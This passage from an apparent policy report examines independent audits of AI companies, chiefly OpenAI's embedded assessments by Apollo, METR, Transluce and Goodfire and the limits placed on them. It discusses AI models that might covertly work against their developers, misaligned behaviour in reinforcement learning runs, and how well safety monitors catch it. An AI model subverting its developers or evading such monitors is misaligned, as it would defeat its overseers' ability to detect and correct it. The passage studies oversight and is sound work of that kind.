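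MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an attempt by AVERI to set standards for this kind of work. AVERI launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. It published a framework with 47 co-authors for auditing AI companies, in which it defines four "AI Assurance Levels" and argues that audits need deep access to be credible. Agreed levels would help readers, because "independently assessed" can currently mean anything from reading a company's summary to working in its offices for months.

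Assessors also need enough time to use their access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details.

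### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. According to Mother Jones, METR published a proposal in October for such assessments, which would ideally give outside researchers access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

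| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; a longer assessment may follow in early 2027 |
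| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

The assessors will see things that outsiders normally can't. METR will get checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), records of what the model did, and the company's monitoring records. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will be able to read safety case documentation and the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

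METR's assessment could produce a particularly useful number. Suppose OpenAI's monitors flagged 30 serious problems in the training run, and METR searched the same records without looking at the flags and found 20, including 12 that the monitors had also found. The monitors therefore caught 12 of METR's 20, or 60 per cent. If the two searches are independent, the total number of problems is about

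$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

Together the two searches found 38 different problems, which leaves about 12 that nobody has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. If some problems are hard for everyone to spot, the true total is higher, but even a minimum estimate would be better than a company's assurance that its monitoring works. METR should do its own search before it looks at the alerts, because otherwise the overlap would be meaningless.

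OpenAI has some control over what the public will learn. It can ask Apollo and Transluce for redactions, though they may explain how the redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it, according to Mowshowitz. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to describe the limits of its work essential. Transluce will likewise list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it.

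The most damaging restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests had missed a serious problem in such a model, it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will get the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

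Some assessors also have ties to OpenAI. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, which helps it know where to look but also gives it a relationship to protect. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. That seems fair, since Goodfire's findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's staff debug their models.

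### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

The assessors' access doesn't match the wording of the pledge. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody gets access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

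Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, all closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, also consider the terms a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. OpenAI reportedly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more nervous about what they tell an assessor.

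Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Some restrictions are reasonable, because an assessor who can copy a model's weights or read private customer data creates new risks. The limits on conversations are harder to defend, because before the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's leaders missed a warning that one of their teams had seen. An assessor who could read staff discussions would have had a chance to notice the warning, while one who met only approved employees would have needed to know whom to ask for.

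Even so, these assessments come closer to testing credibility than SaferAI's scores do. Apollo will examine whether subversive reasoning would be detectable, and OpenAI's plan for controlling its models partly depends on that. Mowshowitz complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a serious gap if the aim is to hold the company to its promises. None will grade the framework as a whole either. Even if METR showed that OpenAI's monitors work very well in one training run, for example, a reader still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had set its thresholds for biological weapons too high.

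### What will mandatory audits check?

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI and five other companies signed this voluntary agreement with President Trump in September 2026. OpenAI says it committed to independent assessments of its "safety controls", a phrase that could cover very different tests. At Birch, an assessor who only confirmed that the filter was switched on could write a favourable report, even if trying to get past the filter would have led to a very different one.

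Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a proposed federal law, the Frontier Act, would require large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and undergo an annual independent compliance audit. They would also have to publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The largest developers would face a further auditing regime.

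An audit that uses the company's own framework as its standard can't find that framework inadequate. Even if audits made the company follow its framework every time, they could raise the chance of acceptable risk only as far as the framework's credibility, and raising it further would require a better framework.

Compliance audits are still worth having because they would catch a company that skips its own tests and create records that later investigators could use. But vague commitments limit these benefits. If a policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, an auditor may be able to check little more than whether the right person signed a document saying that they do. Stelling and colleagues found that the wording of current frameworks often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Annual audits also give companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

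An audit of effectiveness would need a stated risk tolerance to compare the results with. Auditors would need to attack the safeguards themselves and read about the threats the company considered but left out. They would also need permission to conclude that a plan wasn't good enough even though the company had followed it faithfully.

Alaga and colleagues think governments should ultimately decide whether frameworks are adequate, with help from academics and civil society, so that companies don't "grade their own homework". Governments would then have to compete with the companies to hire scarce experts. In the meantime, lawmakers could require auditors to give separate opinions on compliance and effectiveness, and let them say when they don't have enough evidence to judge.
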